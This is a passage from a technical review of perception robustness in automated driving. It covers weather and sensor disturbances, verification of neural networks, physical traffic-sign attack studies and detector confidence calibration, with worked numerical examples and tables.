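| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

Glare reduced performance the most for three of the models, while a blocked lens reduced it the most for Alpamayo, which NVIDIA built for driving. DriveFusionQA performed slightly better on every kind of disturbed image than on clean ones.

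On a second dataset, made up of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy barely changed. Qwen scored 55.8% on clean images and 56.4% with glare. These questions also draw on general driving knowledge, so a model may answer some of them without a good view of the scene, and a stable score is weak evidence of robust perception. A useful control would be to remove the images and measure how far accuracy falls.

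In tests of path planning, the average error can barely change even when bad weather alters many of the planned paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead as a series of 64 points, on 1,996 recorded scenes. Heavy fog raised the average distance between the planned path and the one the car actually took only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres, but it changed the planned path by more than 5 metres in 47.3% of scenes.

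They consider a change of 5 metres enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. However, their measure is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points, so a total of 5 metres could be a shift of about 0.6 metres at each point. The figure shows that fog often changes the plan, but not how often it makes the plan dangerous.

### From recordings to a moving car

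All of these tests use recorded images, so the model's mistakes never change what the camera records next. In a moving car, a small steering error slightly changes the camera's view, which can lead to a larger error. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) measured the effect of this feedback. The researchers applied 72 camera and lidar disturbances to a recording, then used those that ran fast enough in a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars.

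Results on the recording predicted what happened on the road only moderately well. For the camera system, a neural network that steers directly from images, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failures on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order. None of the five worst cases on the recording was among the five worst on the road. Artificial raindrops caused eight times as much steering error on the recording as an edge-sharpening filter. On the road, at the highest severity, the car completed the route with the raindrops, but the run with the filter ended in a collision.

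The correlation for the lidar system was even lower, at 0.40. The car finished its route at the highest severity of one disturbance that thinned out the lidar points, even though this disturbance removed 26% of the detections on the recording. It failed at all three severities of impulse noise, which removed less than 4%. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles disappeared from the detections for a few frames and then reappeared, which may have prevented the planner from settling on a path.

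The study covers one street at low speed, and its lidar system finds obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a trained model. The exact correlations may not hold for other cars. Still, a good score on recorded data is not enough to show that a car will drive safely through the same disturbance.

### Artificial and real bad weather

Adding fog or noise to existing images with filters is the cheapest way to get test data. The images keep their original labels, and since the scene stays the same, any loss in performance comes from the added fog or noise. However, artificial fog may not affect a model in the same way as real fog.

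Agnihotri and colleagues examined this with models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's performance on artificially disturbed images with its performance on real photographs of fog, snow, rain and night. Averaged over all disturbances, the correlation was 0.76. For individual conditions it varied widely:

| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
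| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather. That conclusion holds at most for ranking models. If every model lost twice as much performance in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation could be perfect, and a model that passed the artificial test could still fail on the road.

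Simulating fog more realistically requires the distance to every point in the image. Mohamed and Huang estimate these distances with a neural network and then apply the optical law. In 440 comparisons, people preferred their images to those of an older method 93% of the time. But images that look convincing to people can still differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector. When Mohamed and Huang trained detectors first on this artificial fog and then on real fog, standard training settings left biases from the artificial images that lowered performance in real fog.

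Fog weakens a lidar signal more than the light reaching a camera, because the laser light crosses the fog twice. At a visibility of 100 metres, a camera receives about 22% of the light from an object 50 metres away, while the lidar's return from the same object falls to about 5% of its strength in clear air. The fog also reflects some of the laser light, which creates false points close to the sensor. *Fog-FWL* (2026) points out that common fog models apply the same fog to every laser beam, so they cannot reproduce a bank of fog in front of a single object.

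The measured effect of fog can depend heavily on the fog model. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three models to the same lidar recording, and the system kept on average 95%, 88% and 77% of its detections. Only the simplest model, with which the system lost the most detections, was fast enough to run in the car. Their artificial fog for the camera took almost 0.3 seconds per image, about nine times too long, so they never tested the camera system in fog on the road.

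Simulated worlds take more work to build than filters, but they let the car react and allow tests that would be too dangerous on a street. Their sensors are only approximate. *Fog-FWL* notes that general driving simulators calculate where each laser beam hits a surface but cannot reproduce the full signal that a lidar receives in fog.

Generative AI can produce varied and realistic pictures from existing ones, and Hawkins uses it for glare and rain. However, the generator may also change the object under test. It might smear the text on a stop sign or remove a distant one, and the test would then count an error against the detector for missing a sign that is no longer there. Hawkins has people inspect a random sample of the images. If a fault affects 1% of images, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 will not include it.

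Recordings of real bad weather avoid these problems but are scarce and expensive. Mohamed and Huang had 270,000 clear images to which they could add fog, but only 1,140 images of real fog, with 3,362 labelled objects. They used about 15% of the foggy images, roughly 170, for testing. Fewer people are out in fog, so each foggy image also tends to contain fewer pedestrians and vehicles.

The labels on real recordings can also mislead. Michaelis and colleagues found that a detector kept 99% of its performance in images marked as rainy, 85% in snow and 72% at night, but many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. A team relying on these labels could conclude that its detector copes with rain when it had never been tested in a downpour.

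A team can use filters to find the severity at which performance starts to fall, then spend its budget for real recordings around that point. If it measures visibility during each recording in fog, it can add artificial fog of the same density to clear images of the same road and compare the results. If the results differ, those from artificial fog should not count towards the pass rate in fog.

### Combined disturbances and failed sensors

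Most benchmarks apply one disturbance at a time, although bad weather and low light often occur together, as with fog at dawn or rain at night. Adding up the separate results does not reliably give the combined effect. For example, a detector may recognise a stop sign half covered by ivy from the visible half of its outline, and a clean sign in fog from its overall shape. If the sign is both half covered and in fog, the detector may be unable to use either cue.

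Hawkins asked experts which conditions are hard for human drivers and earlier automated systems, and added images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The requirement for the stop-sign detector covers 1,728 combinations of conditions, too many to test thoroughly. But about 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of levels from any two conditions at least once. Experts still have to choose which combinations of three or more conditions to test.

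Many cars combine several sensors so that one can make up for another. This works less well when the same weather affects more than one of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in fog, and there is fog 5% of the time. Each sensor then misses 3.45% of pedestrians overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1.26% of the time, about ten times the 0.12% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

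Tests of systems that combine sensors should therefore disturb the sensors together in the way real weather does. In the tests in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog blurs the camera image and removes lidar points at the same time, while night affects only the camera. The tests also include a dead camera, a dead lidar, and a lidar with fewer beams or a narrower field of view.

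A faulty sensor that still sends data can cause more trouble than a dead one. Software can easily detect that images have stopped arriving, but a dirty lens still produces images, and the system may continue to use them as if they were reliable. *Repair Before You Fuse* deals with sensors in this state and cites the finding from *MultiCorrupt* that robustness depends strongly on how a system combines its data.

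Radar should help most in fog, because its wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far longer than the width of a fog droplet. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged in fog for this reason. Whether a car benefits depends on its software. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs that combine camera and radar, using eight disturbances of the image and three of the radar data. It found that adding a second sensor does not by itself make a system robust. Current designs rely mainly on the camera and limit the influence of doubtful radar readings. That protects them against bad radar data, but it may also keep the radar from taking over when the camera fails.

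### Counting the errors that endanger the car

Average precision gives equal weight to a pedestrian on the far pavement and one in front of the car. The stop-sign requirement, by contrast, covers only signs on the car's planned path within 80 metres. Robustness tests can apply similar limits to other objects.

Suppose a test in fog includes 200 pedestrians, and the detector misses 20 of them, or 10%. Only 10 of the 200 are in the car's path and within its stopping distance, and the detector misses five of those, so the miss rate that matters most is 50%.

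Some teams may prefer a single number and give each pedestrian a weight w:

weighted miss rate = (sum of w over missed pedestrians) ÷ (sum of w over all pedestrians)

If pedestrians in the path have a weight of 1, the result is 22% when the others have a weight of 0.1 and 43% when they have a weight of 0.01. The result depends heavily on a weight that is hard to justify, so it is clearer to report the two groups separately. Pedestrians outside the path still matter, because someone on the pavement can step into the road.

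The boundary between the groups also changes with the weather. If a wet road halves the deceleration a car can reach, its braking distance doubles. Rain can also make the detector worse at finding distant pedestrians, even though the car needs to find them earlier. A test that uses the dry stopping distance in every condition would leave out some of the most dangerous misses.

Testers can also run the planner on the disturbed input and count the collisions in its planned paths. In *RoboDriveVLM*, severe darkness raised one model's average path error by 36%, from 0.69 to 0.94 metres, and the share of its plans that led to a collision by 86%, from 0.29% to 0.54%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that heavy noise increased path error most when the car had to obey a stop signal or follow another vehicle, situations where an error can quickly cause a crash.

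Distance from the car is not a sufficient measure of danger. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the share of vehicles within 5 metres that their lidar system detected. Even under disturbance, this share averaged at least 94% in the runs that the car completed, and the average was not clearly related to the loss of detections on the recording. The average also could not show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive. For objects in the car's path, a robustness test should therefore also report the largest number of consecutive missed frames in each condition.

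## Testing and proving robustness in the worst case

Tests with fog, glare or noise measure how often a model fails on a sample of disturbed images. Even if the model rarely fails, a few disturbances may reliably cause an error, and an attacker will look for those. Worst-case robustness, often called adversarial robustness, means that no disturbance up to a given size produces a wrong output.

Average and worst-case robustness can differ greatly. Suppose one in a million faint noise patterns makes a classifier mistake a certain stop sign for a speed limit sign. The classifier is right 99.9999% of the time under random noise, but it fails in the worst case, which an attacker may find by searching systematically. Testers cannot try every pattern, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value moves either up or down by one brightness step, the number of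 possible images has 925 digits.

### The robustness radius

The local robustness radius of an image is the size up to which no disturbance causes a wrong output:

r(x) = the largest ε such that M(x + δ) is right for every δ smaller than ε

Here x is the image, M is the model and δ is the disturbance. Researchers usually measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 1/255 lets every value in an ordinary digital image change by one brightness step. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a small change to many.

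A toy network with one input illustrates the radius. The input d is a change in the brightness of a picture of a stop sign:

h₁ = max(0, 1 + d)

h₂ = max(0, 1 + 2d)

m = 1 + 2h₁ − 2h₂

The neurons h₁ and h₂ use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output m is the score for "stop sign" minus the score for the next-best label, so the network is right as long as m is positive. For the undisturbed picture, m is 1.

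A tester tries changes of 0.2 and 0.4 in both directions and finds no error. At d = 0.6, m is −0.2 and the network is wrong, so the radius is at most 0.6. A search can only produce an upper bound. Finding no error at 0.2 and 0.4 does not give a lower bound, because an error could lie between the tested values. Establishing that the radius is at least 0.3 requires a proof that m stays positive for every d between −0.3 and 0.3. The true radius is 0.5, since m equals 1 − 2d when d is above −0.5 and is positive when d is lower.

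Real networks can make errors between the levels of distortion that a test checks. Paterson and colleagues added artificial haze to a picture of a truck and used a binary search to find the level at which a small classifier failed. The search put the limit at 0.365, where the network mistook the truck for a bird. A proof tool found an error at 0.0723, where the network mistook the truck for a car. The network was right again at 0.18 and 0.2, and the search had skipped the earlier errors. The network was weak, classifying only 49% of clean test images correctly. The search and the proof tool agreed on all 30 pictures of speed-limit signs.

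### Proof by bound propagation

To prove a lower bound, a verification tool calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. For the toy network and any d between −0.1 and 0.1, it works like this:

1. 1 + d lies between 0.9 and 1.1. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so h₁ has the same range.
2. 1 + 2d lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₂.
3. m cannot be lower than the value it takes with the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂, which is 1 + 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.2 = 0.4.

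Since 0.4 is positive, no brightness change up to 0.1 causes an error. With a limit of 0.3, the same steps give −0.8, which neither proves that the network is safe nor reveals an error. The calculation combined h₁ at d = −0.3 with h₂ at d = 0.3, and d cannot have both values at once.

One remedy is to split the range. The lower bound on m is then 0.4 for d from −0.3 to 0, 0.4 from 0 to 0.15, and 0.1 from 0.15 to 0.3, which completes the proof. Verification researchers call this branch and bound. Another remedy is to track how each neuron depends on d. Both neurons follow straight lines within this range, and these combine to m = 1 − 2d, so m is at least 0.4 without any splitting. Where a ReLU bends inside the range, the tool encloses it between two straight lines, which introduces some inaccuracy.

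The best tools combine both remedies and run on graphics processors. In a large network, thousands of neurons may respond nonlinearly, and each split can double the number of cases to check.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for small image classifiers trained with the aim of making proofs easier. They allowed every value in an image to change by up to 2/255 and set a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5% of clean images correctly, and the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% of clean images correctly, but the tool proved robustness for only 60.3%.

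The wider network was probably no more fragile than the other. The tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6% of the other's. That leaves about 11% of images that each network got right until a disturbance made it fail. The share of proved images therefore depends on the tool as well as the network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not use a network's internal calculations, so it can handle networks that are too large for bound propagation. Its guarantee is statistical and applies to a new classifier built around the old one:

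1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common label.
3. From the count, calculate a value p such that, with 99.9% confidence, at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive this label.
4. If p is more than one half, no disturbance with an L2 size below R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the most common label.

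Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The method works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a label with a large majority in one must also have a majority in the other.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all of 1,000 copies receive the label "stop sign". Then p is 0.993 and R is 0.62. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, this R covers a change of almost three brightness steps in every pixel value. In a 640-by-640-pixel image, it covers only about a seventh of a step. Using 10,000 copies would raise R only to 0.80.

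For object detectors, researchers have developed median smoothing, which takes the median of each box coordinate across the noisy copies of the image. According to *LipSSD* (2026), such methods are difficult to deploy where a system has to detect objects quickly. For example, with 1,000 copies of each image and 30 images a second, the network would have to run 30,000 times a second.

### Proofs about haze, blur and movement

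Limits of one or two brightness steps per value cover changes that people can hardly notice, while haze greatly alters nearly every pixel. DeepCert, the method of Paterson and colleagues behind the stop-sign haze test, can also prove robustness to haze. It varies only the haze level, between 0 and a chosen limit. A tool named Marabou searches this range for a level at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If Marabou proves that no such level exists, the network is right at every level up to the limit, including those a tester would skip.

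The proof for haze is easier than it seems, because all 3,072 values depend on a single number. Paterson and colleagues proved results only for haze, and tested blur and contrast by search. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A tool could treat blur like haze if somebody described it as a gradual mixture of the sharp and blurred pictures.

Their results also show that a network's resistance to small pixel changes is a poor predictor of its resistance to haze. For one picture of a 70 km/h sign, one network withstood pixel changes of 0.006 and another only 0.002, yet the second tolerated more haze (0.62 versus 0.53). For another picture, both networks withstood pixel changes of 0.002, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

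Any such proof covers the formula and nothing beyond it, so a proof about DeepCert's even haze does not carry over to real fog.

Other researchers have tried to prove robustness to camera movement and partly hidden objects. In one task in the 2026 competition, small networks had to recognise indoor objects as the camera moved. The best tools proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases and found errors in six, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks that locate particular points on an aircraft in an image. When other objects could overlap the aircraft, the share of images with a proof fell rapidly as the number of objects rose.

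### Object detectors in 2025 and 2026

A detector is harder to verify than a classifier because it outputs many boxes instead of a single label. The competition's main detector task uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that at least one box still finds the object, with a score above a threshold, whatever the permitted pixel changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same image size and property, so the task did not get harder in 2026. These are the results of α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, on the detector tasks and two related ones:

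| Task | Input | Average time limit | Proved | Error found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 52 × 52 pixels | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small traffic-sign detector | 2 variable numbers | 6 minutes | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million values | 1 hour | 0 | 6 | 0 |

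Proving 66 of 72 cases is an achievement, but a full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels as the images in these cases. A car's camera takes 9,000 images in the five minutes allowed for one case. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the permitted pixel changes in their description of the YOLOv2 task, so the result is hard to relate to any disturbance on the road. The property also permits any number of false boxes and covers only the network's raw output, not the software that merges boxes and tracks objects. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models.

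The traffic-sign classifiers restrict their weights to two values to save computing power. The most accurate one classified 96% of ordinary test images correctly. The 45 cases come from only nine images, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps, so the 36 errors can't be used to estimate a failure rate for traffic signs in general. They do show that a classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary images and still have poor worst-case robustness. The results for the Collins network, which has about as many input values as a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, suggest that finding errors remains practical at sizes where proofs are still rare.

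Verification tools can have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds its results, and this rounding can matter when an image lies very close to the limit.

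### Manipulated signs and commercial cars

Experiments on research models had suggested that altered traffic signs were a serious threat to cars on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software and used published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs from a detector.

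Of 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two made the same car miss the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled a commercial system in real driving conditions. Together, the results show that some production cars are vulnerable, and that an attack's success against one car is weak evidence that it will work against another.

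Part of the explanation may be how cars store what they detect. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

Suppose there are ten such independent moments. A sign that escapes detection 90% of the time has a 35% chance of being missed all ten times. A false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once. Memory therefore helps protect against missed signs but makes false ones more persistent. The car that missed the altered stop sign had such a memory, so memory does not prevent every miss.

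The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph (8 km/h). At that speed, the camera takes about six times as many images per metre as at 50 km/h, which gives the car more chances to detect a sign. The attacks' low success rate may therefore understate the risk on faster roads. An attacker who knew the car's software might also succeed more often.

### Safety or security

Burton includes deliberate manipulation in robustness, while ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. There is good reason to treat manipulation separately, because a safety argument depends on how often each condition occurs. Engineers can estimate the frequency of fog from weather records, but they can't estimate the frequency of manipulated signs this way, because a method published today could be in use in many places next week.

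A pedestrian faces the same danger whether a sticker, mud or ivy hides the stop sign, and the car cannot distinguish deliberate causes from accidental ones. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend "security-informed safety". Developers carry out a hazard analysis that includes attackers, and review it periodically and whenever they learn of a new threat or vulnerability. This seems the most workable arrangement, because the safety team can test what the car does when it misses a sign, whatever the cause, and the security team can keep the estimate of the threat up to date.

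### What a proof about one image is worth

Bloomfield and colleagues are much more critical of proofs of what they call pointwise robustness, which cover the region around a single image. They write that "we fail to see the claim for which pointwise robustness can provide support". Nobody can list all the images a car will meet, and the size of the region around each test image is arbitrary. Two changes of the same mathematical size can also look very different to a person. The proofs assume an attacker who must make changes that people do not notice, but a real attacker could cover a road sign.

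The objection about future images is strong. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and hardly any of them will match a test image to within one brightness step at every pixel. Ten thousand proofs about test images would therefore cover almost none of the images the car encounters.

One reply is to treat the proofs as a sample. If a tool proves robustness for 950 of 1,000 images drawn at random from the ODD, it would probably succeed for about 95% of all images in the ODD, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The claim then also covers the surroundings of future images. As in ordinary testing, this inference from sample to population fails if the sample is unrepresentative. Paterson and colleagues therefore argue for evaluating many images from every class. They also argue for using changes such as haze, which partly answers the complaint about unrealistic disturbances.

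Burton accepts that no single measurement proves a perception model safe. Developers have to infer safety from several kinds of evidence, and a robustness bound can be one of them. But he requires them to show that the property they measure correlates with the failures that matter for safety. That correlation is doubtful for robustness to small pixel changes, which was a poor predictor of resistance to haze.

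Burton also lists robustness certificates among the measures a car can use while driving. Calculating a certificate for each new image would remove the need to predict which images the car will encounter. However, this currently takes too long for a detector, and the certificate would show only that small changes to the image don't change the output. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the certificate may show that it would still miss them after such changes.

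Bloomfield and colleagues see more promise in verifying functions that engineers can specify completely, such as parts of a planner. Their example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Engineers can state what the network must do across whole ranges of these inputs. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 such questions in about two minutes or less each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Nobody has written an equivalent specification of every camera image that contains a pedestrian.

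## Obtaining confidence values and checking that they are right

Proving that a detector's output is robust takes too long to do for every camera image, but the detector gives a confidence score with every bounding box without extra computation. Before the planner can rely on that score, developers have to know how it is computed and how closely it matches how often the detector is correct.

### Why scores tend to be too high

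For each candidate box, the last layer of a detector outputs a raw number, or logit, for every object class. Many detectors turn a logit z into a score with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. Others use softmax. With either function, any link between the score and the chance of being right has to come from training.

Training usually minimises a loss of −ln(p), where p is the score of the correct label. The loss falls from 0.105 at p = 0.9 to 0.010 at p = 0.99. If a network classifies every training image correctly, with logits of about 3, doubling the weights in its last layer would raise the logits to 6 and the scores from 0.95 to 0.998. This would lower the loss without changing any decisions. The higher scores match the network's accuracy on the training images, where it is always right, but they are much too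 high for new images, where it might be right 90% of the time.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) drew attention to the problem by showing that newer networks were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Researchers mainly attribute this miscalibration to overfitting to the loss, according to *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020).

Post-processing in a detector can change how accurate its confidence scores are. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the object scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, were too low before post-processing and too high after it. Developers should therefore check the scores of the boxes that the planner receives.

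### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the boxes into groups, or bins, by confidence score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of boxes that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |average score in bin b − share of correct boxes in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N is the total. For example, a test might produce 1,000 detections in three bins:

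| Average score | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.065, so the scores are off by 6.5 percentage points on average. It can stay the same even if the scores for one type of object are much further off. Suppose 60 of the 600 boxes in the top bin are distant pedestrians, and only 30 of those are right. The distant pedestrians are then right half as often as the detector reports, while the other 540 boxes are right 94% of the time, which is very close to their scores.

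Boxes with very low scores can also make the ECE misleadingly low. If the same detector outputs another 9,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, and 1% of them are right, their gap is zero and the ECE falls to 0.0065, even though the planner would never receive those boxes. Such boxes may partly explain why the YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested had an ECE below 0.03 in all weather, since the paper's description of the ECE mentions no minimum score.

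The choice of minimum score can even reverse a comparison between detectors. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors and found that the one with the worst calibration at a minimum score of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. An ECE is therefore only informative if testers calculate it at the minimum score the car will use.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee useful scores. If 80% of a detector's boxes are right and it gives every box a score of 0.80, its ECE is zero, but the scores cannot separate right boxes from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is lower when the scores separate the two better. It is 0.16 for this detector. A second detector might give half its boxes a score of 1.0, all of them right, and the other half 0.6, with 60% right. Its ECE is also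 zero, but its Brier score is 0.12.

### Correcting the scores after training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T before the sigmoid or softmax:

corrected score = σ(z ÷ T), or softmax(z ÷ T)

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images held out from training. Overconfident networks usually need a T above 1, which pulls scores towards the middle. This doesn't change the order of the boxes within a class or the detector's average precision. Fitting is quick because T is the only number to find. In *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024), fitting took 32 seconds for an image classifier, compared with 583 and 987 seconds for two more elaborate methods.

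In the example above, a T of 1.34 lowers the score of 0.95 to 0.90, which matches how often those boxes are right. It also lowers 0.80 to 0.74 and 0.55 to 0.54, and the ECE falls from 0.065 to 0.015. But the boxes for distant pedestrians now have a score of 0.90 and are still right only half the time. No single temperature can fix this, because boxes that start with the same score end with the same score.

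Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, because it adds a shift b: corrected score = σ(az + b). With a = 0.87 and b = −0.35, the scores for the first two groups in the example are almost exactly right and the ECE is about 0.006. The third group's score falls to about 0.46, so a car with a threshold of 0.5 would discard those boxes unless its developers also lowered the threshold. A third method, isotonic regression, maps old scores to new ones with a step function that never decreases. It can follow almost any pattern of error, but it needs more data.

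### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A score of 0.5 can have two causes. Fog may blur a pedestrian so much that no detector could be sure from the image, which is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Or the image may be sharp, but the pedestrian is wearing a costume that did not appear in the training images, which is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Developers would like to tell the two apart because data uncertainty calls for a better sensor or slower driving, while more training images would reduce model uncertainty.

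Several methods try to do this by producing many predictions for the same input and splitting their total uncertainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is, and for a yes-or-no question it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If ten networks all give a score of 0.5, the entropy of their average score is 1 bit. The networks don't disagree, so under the formula all of it counts as uncertainty from the data. If five networks give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the average is again 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit, but 0.92 bits now come from disagreement and count as uncertainty from the model.

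In practice, the two parts of the uncertainty rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on a large collection of photographs. For the 12 methods to which the formula applied, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in training, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

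One pair of separate measures, an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and an image's distance from the training data, had a correlation of only 0.15. But the distance measure had been tuned on the same kind and severity of image disturbance as the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. A vehicle therefore cannot yet rely on such methods to determine whether fog or an unfamiliar object caused a low score.

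Dividing uncertainty into two kinds is also coarse. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of uncertainty. One is the concept itself, because people labelling images may disagree about who counts as a pedestrian. Others include labelling mistakes and sensors mounted differently in the car than during data collection. A network trained on inconsistent labels can learn to reproduce them with high confidence.

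### Other ways to estimate confidence

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time. If the scores for a box are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30, their average is 0.70, and their spread indicates how unsure the model is. A deep ensemble takes the average and spread of scores from several networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

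Both methods need extra computation. With six predictions per image and 30 images a second, the car has to run a network 180 times a second. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) describes the resulting delay as often prohibitive for automated driving. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and the memory needed in the car. Its members usually learn from the same images, so if those images contain no wheelchair users, all the members may agree on the same mistake.

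Some networks learn to predict their own errors in a single run. For a box edge, the network outputs a position x̂ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

(x − x̂)² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where x is the true position. If the error is typically 4 pixels, this loss is lowest when σ is 4. A smaller σ makes the first term large, and a larger one raises the second. The method costs almost nothing while driving, but the network learns σ from errors on training images, which may be smaller than those on the road. Other networks have an extra output that predicts the chance that a label is correct, with the same limitation.

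In evidential learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. A common version adds one to each class's evidence, and a class's score is its share of the total. Evidence of 8 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background" gives "pedestrian" a score of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, and evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same score, 90 ÷ 100. The second prediction has a total ten times as large, so an unusual detail should be less likely to change it. However, ordinary training images give the network no examples of when to report little evidence. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, two evidential methods were clearly better than the others at predicting which answers were right. But they also made more mistakes, so they had no advantage once the system was allowed to withhold uncertain answers.

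### Simple methods against complex ones

Recent comparisons on detectors favour the simplest methods. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested a camera detector and a lidar detector that place boxes in space, using drives with ten classes of object. They calculated the calibration error separately for each class and averaged the results over a range of score thresholds. These are some of their results, in per cent:

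| Method | Camera: calibration error | Camera: mAP | Lidar: calibration error | Lidar: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8.6 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 6 runs | 9.5 | 36.9 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| Ensemble of 6 networks | 9.1 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 50.8 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 38.3 | 10.1 | 54.5 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 38.3 | 7.8 | 54.5 |
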